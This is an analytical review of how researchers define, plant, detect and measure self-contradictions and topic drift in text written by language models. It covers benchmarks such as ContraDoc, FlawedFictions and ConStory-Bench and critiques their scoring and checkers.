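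Chang and colleagues use "inconsistency" more broadly than Reinhart, to include discrepancies in character development and themes. A character's odd behavior often has an explanation that the text leaves out. Readers of "Little Red Riding Hood" may ask why the wolf doesn't eat the girl when they first meet in the forest. The tale doesn't give the wolf's motive, but it doesn't contradict itself, because there is a possible world in which the wolf has a good reason to wait.

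### Hard cases

"The shop was closed" and "The shop was open" can both be true if they describe different days. To decide whether two such statements contradict each other, an annotator needs to know when each one holds and whether anything could have changed in between. Some facts can't change, so a text contradicts itself if it says a character was born in Cairo and later says the same character was born in Lima.

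A contradiction can closely resemble a missing event. In a summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, a dragon is in a year-long sleep and then chases the prince. In the original tale, his brothers wake him in between. Ahuja and colleagues call the summary a clear contradiction, but readers can imagine that something woke the dragon early, so by the strict definition the summary only leaves out an event.

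**A character may lie or be mistaken.** A story might say, "Paul told the police that he had never met her. He had been married to her for six years." This is not a contradiction, because the narrator asserts only that Paul made the claim. Whether two statements contradict each other depends on who asserts each one. Ahuja and colleagues found that models often missed this and reported an error when a character was bluffing or only pretending to be nice.

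Contradictions are harder to assess when the narrator may be unreliable. Suppose a man tells his own story, writes that he has never owned a gun, and later describes cleaning his old revolver. The text as a whole can still be consistent, because he may be lying. But this defense would excuse any contradiction in any first-person text, so it needs support from elsewhere in the text, such as a motive for lying, a witness who disagrees or a later confession. An encyclopedia article has no such narrator, and readers take its statements as the author's own.

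A **plot twist** can look like a contradiction until the text explains it. If Uncle Leo drowns in chapter two and walks into the kitchen in chapter nine, the annotator must read on to find out whether he faked his death. If he did, the first statement is a report of what the family believed. Without an explanation, the two chapters contradict each other.

An author may also correct an earlier statement: "The bridge opened in 1931. Actually, that was when work began, and it opened in 1934." The author has withdrawn the first sentence, so it doesn't contradict the second. The annotator still has to check which date the rest of the text uses, because the text is contradictory if the conclusion again gives 1931 as the opening date.

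Whether a vague quantity contradicts an exact one depends on how much precision the context requires. "About forty guests" is compatible with a list of 43 names, but a nurse would not accept 43 milligrams of some drugs as "about forty". *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules* (2023) acknowledges that it is partly subjective whether two statements contradict each other or only deviate slightly. Even so, some cases are clear. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, an account with over 500,000 followers loses "around half - some 4,000", and no reasonable reading of "around half" covers that number. Scarecrow classes the mistake as Bad Math, although it is also a contradiction.

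### How often short texts contradict themselves

In Scarecrow, GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the four models, had the fewest self-contradictions. The larger models, including GPT-3, had more, and paragraphs by journalists had fewer than those larger models. Dou and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Small wrote too incoherently to contradict itself. A text has to make a clear claim before it can contradict that claim, and much of this model's output was confusing or unrelated to the prompt. In one example, annotations for those two faults cover the entire paragraph.

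This explanation is plausible, but Dou and colleagues didn't test it. They could, for instance, have compared only the passages that made sense. If the explanation is right, a low rate of contradiction can be a sign of very bad text as well as good text.

Scarecrow also uses "contradiction" more loosely than the strict definition allows. In one of its examples, a company plans to lay off many employees but has no plans to cut employees' hours. Both could be true if the remaining staff keep their usual hours. In another, McDonald's considers replacing its cardboard packaging and also wants to use fewer plastic bags. The change of subject is abrupt, but both statements could be true. The workers therefore probably marked some statements that fit together awkwardly but don't contradict each other.

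In GPT-4's book summaries, Chang and colleagues report 0.97 inconsistencies per 100 sentences with incremental updating and 1.03 with hierarchical merging. Inconsistency was the only one of their eight error types that hierarchical merging didn't reduce, possibly because the model writes the partial summaries separately, so they may disagree when it merges them.

But the difference is too small to need explaining. The published totals imply about 37 inconsistencies in 100 summaries with incremental updating and 29 in 100 with hierarchical merging. Hierarchical merging produced shorter summaries, so it had slightly fewer inconsistencies per summary even though its rate per sentence was slightly higher.

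The proofreaders may have missed others. Annotators for *SNaC* also had to mark the earlier passage that an inconsistent one conflicted with. Their agreement on inconsistencies (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.18 among the researchers and 0.13 among the crowd workers. Maimon and Tsarfaty's raters reached 0.86 on consistency errors in much shorter stories. Some of the gap arises because those raters judged whole sentences, while *SNaC* measured agreement on individual words.

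### Contradictions planted in documents

To test whether a program can find contradictions, researchers need texts in which they know where the contradictions are. The simplest way to get them is to plant them. (ConStory-Bench instead uses long stories written by models.)

ContraDoc has 449 documents with a planted contradiction and 442 without one. The documents are news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, each 100 to 2,200 tokens long. GPT-4 picked statements in each document and wrote contradictory versions of them. A program then either added a contradictory version to the document or replaced the original statement with it, and discarded results that didn't read smoothly. Human annotators checked that the contradictions were real and sorted them into eight types.

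Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. When the models had to answer only yes or no to whether a document contradicted itself, they were right 50 to 54 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. GPT-4 recognized 8 percent of the contradictory documents. When it was told that a document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, its list included the planted one 70 percent of the time. Its main weakness was therefore in deciding whether a document contained a contradiction.

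People also found the task hard. In a sample of 150 documents, they recognized the contradiction and pointed to the right sentence in 27 percent of the documents that contained one, compared with 35 percent for GPT-4.

In the five-sentence task, GPT-4's success depended heavily on the type of contradiction:

| Type | Found by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 87.7% |
| Negation | 85.1% |
| Opinion | 61.4% |
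| Cause | 55.6% |
| Emotion | 50.0% |

Li and colleagues suggest that models have had more training in checking facts than in following emotions. But some of the harder types may also contain weaker contradictions. Their example of a causal contradiction is "I slam the door", followed by "After I do that, the door opens", which could easily happen if the latch didn't catch.

GPT-4 found 89 percent of contradictions between statements more than four sentences apart, but only 51 percent of those within a single sentence. Li and colleagues think the types of contradiction differed between the two groups, so the result doesn't show that distance makes contradictions easier to find.

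Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. GPT-4o was right about 74 percent of the time, and Llama 3.2 90B about 64 percent. The fairest comparison is with GPT-4 when it also had to give evidence. It was right 66 percent of the time, so the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o was modest.

Tan and colleagues focused more on the evidence that models give. A model that lists every sentence in a document will always include the right one, so they also measured the share of listed sentences that were correct. Their best method removes the sentences a model has listed and prompts it again until it finds no more. A final prompt tells the model to discard weak candidates.

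Ahuja and colleagues built FlawedFictions, a test that uses contradictions running through a whole plot. A model splits a story into three acts, picks a fact from the first, and rewrites the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then join the original first act to the rewritten second and third. Human checkers accepted about 70 percent of the results. The main set has 207 contradictory stories and 207 originals, averaging about 730 words. A second set of 200 fairy tales averages 2,700 words.

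The table gives the share of stories that each model classified correctly. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Reader | Shorter stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| English undergraduates | 0.76 | Not tested |

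The best model matched the students on the shorter stories, but the students judged only 50 of them. The students mostly overlooked details, while models tended to invent problems by miscounting living characters, misjudging how much time had passed or objecting to fairy-tale magic. More reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o1 did slightly worse at high effort than at low. All these models have since had several successors, so the scores don't measure what current ones can do.

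Ahuja and colleagues then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for errors in stories that models had written, with a second prompt to check each error it reported. It flagged 14 percent of the original tales and 27 to 53 percent of the modern retellings, depending on the model that wrote them. In a separate set, it flagged 31 percent of the originals and at least 45 percent of the summaries. The detector misclassified about a quarter of the stories in the main test, so these percentages aren't reliable error rates. The gap between originals and retellings is more reliable evidence, though the modern setting may have caused false alarms by making magic kept from the original tale look like a mistake.

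### Contradictions in conversation

Two people in a conversation can disagree without either being inconsistent. The annotation guide in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) therefore excludes differences of opinion or circumstances from contradictions, but it does count a reply in which the speaker seems to have forgotten or misremembered what the other person said about themselves.

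*I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) presents an early test of whether the last utterance in a dialogue contradicts an earlier one. One of its methods compares that utterance with everything the same speaker said earlier. This avoids mistaking disagreement between the speakers for contradiction, but it can lose information, since a pronoun may refer to something the other speaker mentioned.

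*CDConv* (2022) examined 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO, and found roughly one contradiction per conversation of about 30 turns. In 54 percent of the cases the chatbot contradicted the earlier conversation, and in 18 percent it confused its own role with the user's. Other replies contradicted themselves.

*A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) gives an example of role confusion. One speaker had taken photographs in the snow, while the other had rain all weekend. A chatbot meant to continue as the first speaker wrote that it had enjoyed "the cold rain". On average, 35 percent of responses from the study's eight response generators were contradictory after a question phrased as a statement ("You had snow?"), compared with 30 percent in other contexts. These rates probably overstate the problem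 in ordinary conversation, because the researchers set out to collect contradictions.

*Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (2024) adds a larger set of more than 12,000 dialogues, over half of which contain contradictions. Each contradictory dialogue comes with an explanation of where the conflict is, so researchers can test whether a model can explain the contradiction and repair it.

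*VISTA* (2025) tested GPT-5 and other models on 500 dialogues from the 2024 collection of chatbot responses, half of them contradictory. Its method breaks a reply into separate claims and checks each one. Without the full conversation, one model scored an F1 of 1.6 out of 100. Adding the conversation to the prompts greatly improved the results, by 61.2 points in one case, mainly because the models missed fewer contradictions.

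## Contradictions in long generated texts

Planted contradictions test whether a program can find errors, but measuring how often models make them requires searching unaltered text that models wrote. *Lost in Stories* (Microsoft and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, March 2026) does this for long stories. Its test, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words.

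The researchers used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to turn existing stories into four kinds of task. In **generation** (751 prompts), a model gets only a basic idea, such as a dog that has to give up table scraps because of a diseased pancreas. In **continuation** (432), it extends an opening. In **expansion** (422), it works from an outline, and in **completion** (395), it writes the middle of a story from its beginning and ending.

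### What ConStory-Bench counts

The benchmark has five categories of error with 19 subtypes:

- **Timeline and plot:** conflicting dates; conflicting durations; a person in two places at once; effects without a cause; faulty causal logic; abandoned plot elements.
- **Characterization:** contradictory memories; knowledge that doesn't fit a character's background; unexplained changes in skill; forgotten abilities.
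- **World-building:** breaches of the story's own rules; breaches of its social norms; contradictory geography.
- **Facts and details:** changes in appearance; confused names; numbers that don't match.
- **Narrative style:** confused perspective; changes of tone; changes of style.

A contradiction in the strict sense requires assertions that can't all be true, and at least six of these subtypes don't meet that definition. If a detective receives an anonymous letter in chapter one and nobody mentions it again, the plot element is abandoned, but nothing in the story contradicts the letter's arrival. An effect without a cause is a missing explanation, like the causal omissions in BooookScore. A character who can pick locks but doesn't try to may have panicked. The three style subtypes concern how the narrator tells the story, not what happens in it. Other subtypes are borderline. For example,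 a peasant who insults the king may go unpunished by luck.

The researchers also used o4-mini as an LLM judge to find the errors. It reads a story with a separate prompt for each category and picks out suspicious passages. It then compares them in pairs, decides whether the two passages contradict each other, and records both quotations, their positions and its reasoning. The quotations are useful because anyone can check them. But comparing pairs can miss contradictions that involve three statements.

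### How the scores work

Longer stories offer more opportunities for error, so the main score is a density:

errors / (words / 10,000).

A story with two errors in 8,000 words has a density of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average of its stories' densities. This gives short stories a lot of influence, since a single error in 1,000 words gives a density of 10. The researchers depart from this formula in their worked example, where they divide the six errors in five stories by the total of 32,800 words to get 1.83 errors per 10,000 words. Averaging the five densities would give 1.43.

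Density has another weakness, which is that a model can score well by stopping early. The researchers therefore also calculate a quality score for each story:

words / (1 + errors).

A story of 9,000 words with one error scores 9,000 / 2 = 4,500, which beats a flawless story of 3,000 words, which scores 3,000. With two errors, the longer story would also score 3,000. For each prompt, the researchers rank the models by this score, and a model's average rank over all prompts is its second result. The score's weighting of length against errors is arbitrary, and nobody asked readers whether they would weigh them the same way.

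Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, note that the released ConStory-Bench code counts how many error subtypes occur in a story, not how many errors. A story that gets five ages wrong would therefore count the same as a story that gets one wrong.

### Results for models of 2025

The table shows a selection of the systems. A lower figure is better for both density and rank.

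| System | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story | Average words | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 0.09 | 9,050 | 3.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 0.16 | 5,584 | 7.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.37 | 8,929 | 4.90 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 0.18 | 4,949 | 8.45 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 0.53 | 13,393 | 5.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.09 | 1,241 | 17.59 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 0.84 | 8,399 | 6.94 |
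| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 0.38 | 1,442 | 18.07 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of errors per story, about one in every eleven stories, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. The ranking favors length strongly. DOME, a system that writes in several steps from an outline, ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro although its density is more than three times as high. (An appendix gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a density of 0.302 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.305, so the main table may have confused them, but this makes no practical difference.)

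Most systems made the most errors in facts and details and in the timeline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.224 errors per 10,000 words in facts and details and 0.128 in the timeline, but only 0.017 in characterization. Claude's category figures add up to less than its overall error density, apparently because the researchers divided total errors by total words for each category but averaged the error densities of individual stories for the overall score.

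Generation was the hardest of the four tasks for 21 of the 33 systems in the full results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an error density of 0.67 in generation and 0.39 in continuation. The researchers suggest that a model has more trouble when it has to invent everything itself. GPT-5 was an exception. Its error density was highest in completion, where the story has to reach a predetermined ending.

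### How far to trust the counts

To test the checker, the researchers had a Qwen3 model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors, 200 from each category. The checker flagged 622 errors and was right about 550 of them, so its precision was 0.884 and its recall 0.550. Recall was highest for facts and details (0.625) and lowest for style (0.350).

Two professional web novelists did much worse. They found 17.1 percent of the errors according to the study's text, but 13.9 percent according to its table, which puts their share of the factual errors at only about 7 percent. However, they earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. If each of them read every story, they had about five minutes for each, assuming eight-hour days. The comparison shows that hurried readers miss most errors, but not how many a careful editor would find.

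The checker's low recall suggests that the published densities are too low. If it performed the same way on ordinary stories, the true densities would be about 1.6 times the published ones (0.884 / 0.550), or 0.18 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5 and 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

But the test stories had five planted errors each, unlike ordinary stories. In the test, the checker raised 72 false alarms, or 0.36 per story. GPT-5's stories averaged only 0.09 flags of any kind, so either false alarms are rarer in ordinary stories or some of the 72 were real errors that the Qwen3 model made by accident. The precision measured in the test therefore doesn't apply to ordinary stories. Where real errors are very rare, even a few false alarms could make up most of the flags.

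The study's own examples suggest that false alarms do occur. It prints five representative findings, one from each category, and judging by the quoted passages, three of them are not errors:

- A narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later tells someone it has been "About six years". The checker's explanation treats the first statement as a claim to ten years on the road. It only puts the start at about 1990, and the conversation could take place in 1996.
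- A musician lives beneath a ruined opera house and remembers a night when it was full of life. A ruin can have a livelier past.
- The checker reports a slip from the third person into the first because a first-person narrator also writes, "The cabin trembled under the weight of Froshi's grief". Any first-person narrator could write that sentence.

In a convincing example of a contradiction in facts and details, a character named Dorian has blue eyes, but a few paragraphs later he and his twin both have emerald eyes.

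The ranking of the models is more reliable than the densities, because the same checker evaluated all their stories. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than fourfold, so moderate differences in the checker's error rate on the two models' stories wouldn't reverse it. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6 is far too small to interpret.

### Errors that occur together

Stories with one type of error are somewhat more likely to have others. Across all models, errors in facts and details correlated with errors in characterization (0.304), world-building (0.255) and the timeline (0.176). Style errors had almost no correlation with the other types. The researchers conclude that factual errors share a cause with characterization, world-building and timeline errors, and that style errors have a different cause.

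These correlations are weak. At a correlation of 0.304, one type of error accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the other. The correlations also vary by model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, style and factual errors correlated at 0.429, more strongly than any pair did across all models.

Part of the overlap may come from the method, because the judge reads each story once per category and can report one mistake under several. A wrong age, for example, could appear as a mismatched number, a conflicting duration and a false memory. Wan and Chen found the same duplication with a different judge, which reported each planted contradiction under about four subtypes on average. Length could also contribute, since a long story has more room for errors of every kind.

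### Where in a story the contradictions fall

For each error, the checker recorded where the story established a fact and where it contradicted it, as a percentage of the story's length. The researchers report averages for seven subtypes:

| Subtype | Fact | Contradiction | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| Numbers | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Rules of the world | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% |
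| Geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% |
| Memories | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% |
| Names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Perspective | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

The study states that contradictions mostly fall between 40 and 60 percent of the way through a story, but its averages don't support this. Only the averages for dates and numbers are in that range, and the one for numbers is barely inside it. The study also gives separate averages for each of eight models, and 21 of these 56 averages are in that range.

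An average position can't show whether contradictions cluster. If half came at the very beginning of a text and half at the very end, the average would be 50 percent even though none were in the middle. Some of the figures for single models are also based on very few errors. GPT-5's density for world-building corresponds to about five errors in 1,990 stories, and its averages for both geography and the rules of the world are based on those five.

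If anything, the contradictions come earlier than they would by chance. If the two conflicting passages fell at random points, the later one would on average be two-thirds of the way through the story. Models may make more of these errors in the first half of a story, or the checker may miss more of them in the second half.

In a story of 9,000 words, contradictory passages are on average about 2,800 words apart for errors of geography and about 400 words apart for errors of perspective. A writer or program that rereads only the last page could therefore catch many errors of perspective, but would need notes on the whole story to catch a change in a town's location.

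### Entropy as a warning sign

A model's uncertainty might show where errors are likely. Researchers can measure it as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the likeliest candidates. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain, 1 bit if two are equally likely, and 2 bits if four are. The ConStory-Bench team compared passages that contained errors with the average for the whole text, using two small Qwen3 models:

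| Model | Whole text | Passages with errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.07 bits | 1.28 bits | +19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.14 bits | 1.28 bits | +12% |

The models also assigned lower probabilities to the tokens they chose in those passages. The researchers propose using high entropy as a signal to stop and check the text.

The comparison doesn't show whether this would work. Errors often involve names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are right. When a story first gives a character's age, almost any number would do, so entropy is high even though there is nothing yet to contradict. A fairer test would compare wrong ages with correct ones. An average difference of 12 to 19 percent is also weak evidence about any single passage, and the researchers didn't report how many errors a given threshold would catch or how many error-free passages it would flag.

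### Keeping a record while writing

The long gaps suggest that a system should keep notes. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds this to an existing model without further training. It writes a story one scene at a time and keeps two records. The fixed record holds the premise, the rules of the world, the characters' permanent attributes and the style. The changing record holds past events, the current state of people and things, their relationships, the timeline and unresolved plot points.

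Suppose that in the next scene Ada drops the only key to the chapel down a well. The program goes through these steps:

1. It retrieves the relevant entries, including where the key is now.
2. It sets conditions for the scene. Ada must have the key at the start and must not have it at the end, and nobody may open the chapel in between.
3. The model writes a draft.
4. The program checks the draft against the conditions and the records, and scores each sentence for uncertainty.
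5. If the draft breaks a condition, the model rewrites the offending sentences and the program checks again.
6. If the scene passes, the program adds it to the story and updates the changing record. A scene that still fails after several attempts leaves the record as it was.

The uncertainty scores only determine how much checking and repair a scene gets. If a model doesn't supply token probabilities, the program estimates uncertainty from the variety of words and the density of punctuation, which is a much cruder measure than entropy.

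Li and colleagues tested ConWriter on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, five from each task, with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. They used the original checker. Each cell gives the density for the model writing on its own, followed by the density with ConWriter:

| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 → 0.04 | 0.41 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.16 |
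| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 → 0.13 | 0.64 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.03 |

ConWriter never did worse, but some of the improvements are smaller than they look. For Qwen3.5-Plus with a 3,000-word minimum, Li and colleagues report a 79 percent reduction in error density. We can calculate from the published densities and lengths that each set of 20 stories contained one flagged error, both with and without ConWriter. Without ConWriter, the error was in a story of about 3,000 words; with it, the error was in one of about 14,000, nearly five times the minimum.

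The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are stronger. At 12,000 words, the same calculation gives 16 flagged errors without ConWriter and eight with it, in stories of similar length. The comparison is still slightly biased toward ConWriter, because its internal checks cover much the same categories as the benchmark.

Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write 3,000-word stories. The density rose from 0.13 to 0.75 without the changing record, to 0.68 without the checks on conditions, and to 0.55 without the uncertainty scores. Each part seems to help, but 20 stories are too few to rank the three parts reliably.

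In a sample of five prompts, the method used between three and thirteen times as many tokens as the model on its own. It also failed with GPT-5 at the two longer lengths. When the program reported many violations, GPT-5 sometimes left them uncorrected, or corrected them but no longer met the required length.

### Does density rise with length?

In the original ConStory-Bench results, the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. The correlation between the two was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steep it is, so DeepSeek's stories didn't necessarily deteriorate faster. If errors are exactly proportional to length, the number of errors per word stays the same.

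ConWriter's tests are a better way to study the effect of length on errors because the researchers set the length. Of the nine models they tested writing on their own, seven had a lower error density at 12,000 words than at 3,000. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, fell from 0.97 to 0.37. Li and colleagues conclude that length generally raises the risk of error but that error density doesn't always rise with it. They point to the small sample and to differences between models, and note that the same few errors can give a lower density in a longer story.

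The checker may also partly explain the falling density. Wan and Chen had a judge read complete stories of 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words generated by an early version of their own writing system. The judge reported 3.7, 6.8 and 9.3 contradictions per story. It found only 2.5 times as many in the longest stories as in the shortest, though they were five times as long, so the density fell by half. Wan and Chen attribute this to the judge not listing every error in a very long text. The same thing could happen on a smaller scale between 3,000 and 12,000 words, in which case a falling density would result from the checker missing more errors in the longer stories.

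Their solution is to have the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge then has about the same amount of text to search for errors at every length, and can still compare it with everything before. They tested two models of 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each with two ways of remembering the story. In one, the model rewrites a running summary after every chapter. In the other, called NSTAgent, it keeps separate entries for characters, past events and promises the plot has yet to fulfill, and can search earlier chapters. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words:

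| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

Density rises from 10,000 to 20,000 words because in the shortest stories the judge searches everything, including the opening chapters, where there is little earlier text to contradict. From 20,000 words on, density with a summary rises only slightly, and with NSTAgent it shows no clear trend. The end of a novel therefore seems to contain hardly more contradictions than the end of a story a fifth as long.

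The models still don't remember everything. In one GPT-5.6 Luna novel, a character says she was born in 1961. A later summary changes this to "approximately 1963", and near the end she gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. The summary was over 4,000 words long, so the problem wasn't lack of space. Each rewrite of the summary gave the model another chance to alter a detail, much as compression removed explanations from GPT-4's book summaries. Separate entries avoid this because an update leaves most of them untouched, but they can't prevent a model from getting a fact wrong before it is recorded. NSTAgent's worst result relative to the summary was a horror story in which Bishop Armitage becomes Bishop Haldane after the opening.

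On *NarrativeWorldBench*, a test based on audio drama, the F1 scores of leading proprietary models fell by 0.18 to 0.21 between 10 and 200 episodes. But the test measures narrative structure, such as the beats of a plot, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more contradictions.

### Why newer results differ so much

Wan and Chen's error densities are far higher than those from the original checker. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing on its own, had 0.66 errors per 10,000 words in ConWriter's 12,000-word test. In Wan and Chen's 10,000-word test, it had 6.2 when they counted subtypes as ConStory-Bench does and 9.3 when they counted every reported contradiction. Both tests used prompts from the same benchmark, so most of the difference probably comes from Wan and Chen's judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its instructions.

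They also tested this judge, and it detected all 120 contradictions that they planted in stories, including pairs about 100,000 words apart. The planted statements were conspicuous, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge detects subtle errors. It also raised many false alarms. Of 24 pairs of inserted statements that agreed with each other, it reported a quarter as the type of contradiction being tested and 79 percent as some kind of error, usually a change of style. The original checker probably reports too few errors and this one too many, so neither gives a reliable rate.

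Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, tested four models with a third judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 38 ConStory-Bench prompts. Writing from a single prompt, the models had these densities:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.520 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.199 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.067 |

GPT-5.5's figure of 0.067 is lower than GPT-5's 0.113 in the original study, but this is weak evidence of progress. The judge was different, and if the stories were about 9,000 words long, 0.067 corresponds to two or three errors across all 38 stories. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also identical to the original study's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would be a surprising coincidence given the different model, prompts and judge.

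Ma and colleagues also tested five systems that write in several stages, including their own, MUSE. With each of the four models, all five systems produced more errors per word than the model writing alone. With GPT-5.5, MUSE had an error density of 2.117, about 30 times that of the model alone. MUSE writes each scene in a fresh session, with selected notes and the end of the previous scene, so the model has no access to most of the story, whereas a model writing in one pass has access to all the text so far.

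This seems to conflict with ConWriter, where writing in stages reduced errors. The results may differ because ConWriter checks each scene against a record of facts before accepting it, while MUSE's review also looks at style, structure and character. The model loses context when a story is split up, and a system's notes and checks have to make up for at least that loss. At 10,000 words, NSTAgent reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's density only from 8.0, when the model wrote alone, to 6.8. At 100,000 words, the story almost always has to be split up, because these models can't reliably write that much in one pass.

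### From stories to reports

All these rates come from fiction. The ConStory-Bench paper notes that technical documents and academic papers have their own conventions, and some of the benchmark's error subtypes don't apply to them, such as those about a character's memories or forgotten abilities. Other subtypes apply directly. A report can give two dates for one event, or a total that doesn't match its parts. It can also promise an analysis in the introduction and never provide it, the equivalent of an abandoned plot element.

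Unlike stories, reports can contradict themselves because they draw on documents that may disagree. One section might put a city's population at 1.2 million and another at 1.4 million, each figure copied correctly from its source, because the sources draw the city's boundary in different places. A record of earlier statements would reveal the conflict, but a repair like ConWriter's, which changes one figure to match the other, would make the report unfaithful to a source. The writer has to explain that the two figures cover different areas.

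## Topic drift, irrelevant detail and repetition

A text that never contradicts itself can still wander off its subject, dwell on details that don't matter or say the same thing twice. Reinhart's condition of relevance rules out the first two faults and perhaps the third. It goes back to Grice's essay "Logic and Conversation" (1975), which explains how people can mean more than they literally say. Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them. He described what cooperation requires in four groups of maxims:

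- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Maimon and Tsarfaty connect Reinhart's relevance condition to Grice's maxims of relation and manner. The maxim of quantity also applies, since a writer who gives more information than the purpose requires is including irrelevant detail.

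Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating even when a remark seems to break a maxim. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy, and mentions only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. Neither fact is about philosophy, so readers conclude that the teacher has nothing good to say about the student's work. An annotator therefore can't call a sentence irrelevant just because its literal content is off topic.

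"Be relevant" also leaves open what a sentence should be relevant to. One useful idea is that every text answers a question, stated or not. An exam essay answers a stated question, while a newspaper article about a bakery closing probably answers the unstated question "Why did the bakery close?" The main question breaks down into smaller ones, such as when sales fell and whether the rent went up. A sentence is relevant if it answers one of these questions or helps readers understand or believe an answer.

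This fits Giora's argument that a name alone cannot serve as a topic. If the question is why the bakery closed, the color of its door is irrelevant unless it contributed to the closure. Readers may still disagree about relevance if nobody has stated the question.

### Four ways to lose the subject

The examples in this table all come from imaginary answers to "Why did the bakery close?"

| Fault | What happens | Example |
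|---|---|---|
| Topic drift | Each sentence follows from the last, but the text ends up answering another question | The bakery's oven burned wood. Wood prices doubled after a hard winter. Hard winters kill the beetles that attack pine trees. The beetles lay their eggs under the bark. |
| Sudden change of subject | A sentence takes up an unrelated question | The bakery's rent doubled. Penguins can't fly. |
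| Failure to follow the prompt | The text keeps to one question, but not the one it was given | A history of how the bakery made its bread |
| Irrelevant detail | The text keeps to its question but includes a fact that doesn't help to answer it | The landlord, who has a cousin in Oslo, doubled the rent. |

Drift is the hardest of these to mark, because no single sentence is clearly wrong. The price of wood helps to explain the bakery's costs, and the winter explains the price. The beetles are the first detail that readers don't need, but that sentence alone would be a harmless aside. It becomes drift because the text never returns to the bakery. Span annotation suits errors in particular words, so an annotator has to choose whether to mark the point where the text leaves its topic or everything after it. Comparing neighboring sentences would not reveal the drift, as with Giora's chain about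 Ronit, Uri and Orit.

Researchers sometimes use "drift" for sudden changes of subject as well as gradual ones. *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025) gives an example of what it calls associative drift. Asked to continue "The bat flew out of the cave and hit the", a model wrote "ground" and went straight on to Batman, the superhero. Only a word connects the two subjects, as in Enkvist's text about the black car. The researchers designed the prompt to provoke this kind of mistake, so the example doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

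A text that doesn't follow its prompt may still be coherent to someone who never sees the prompt. A history of a bakery's bread, for example, may not fit the headline it was written for but would make a good article under another. Whether failing to follow the prompt counts as a coherence error therefore depends on whether readers see the prompt.

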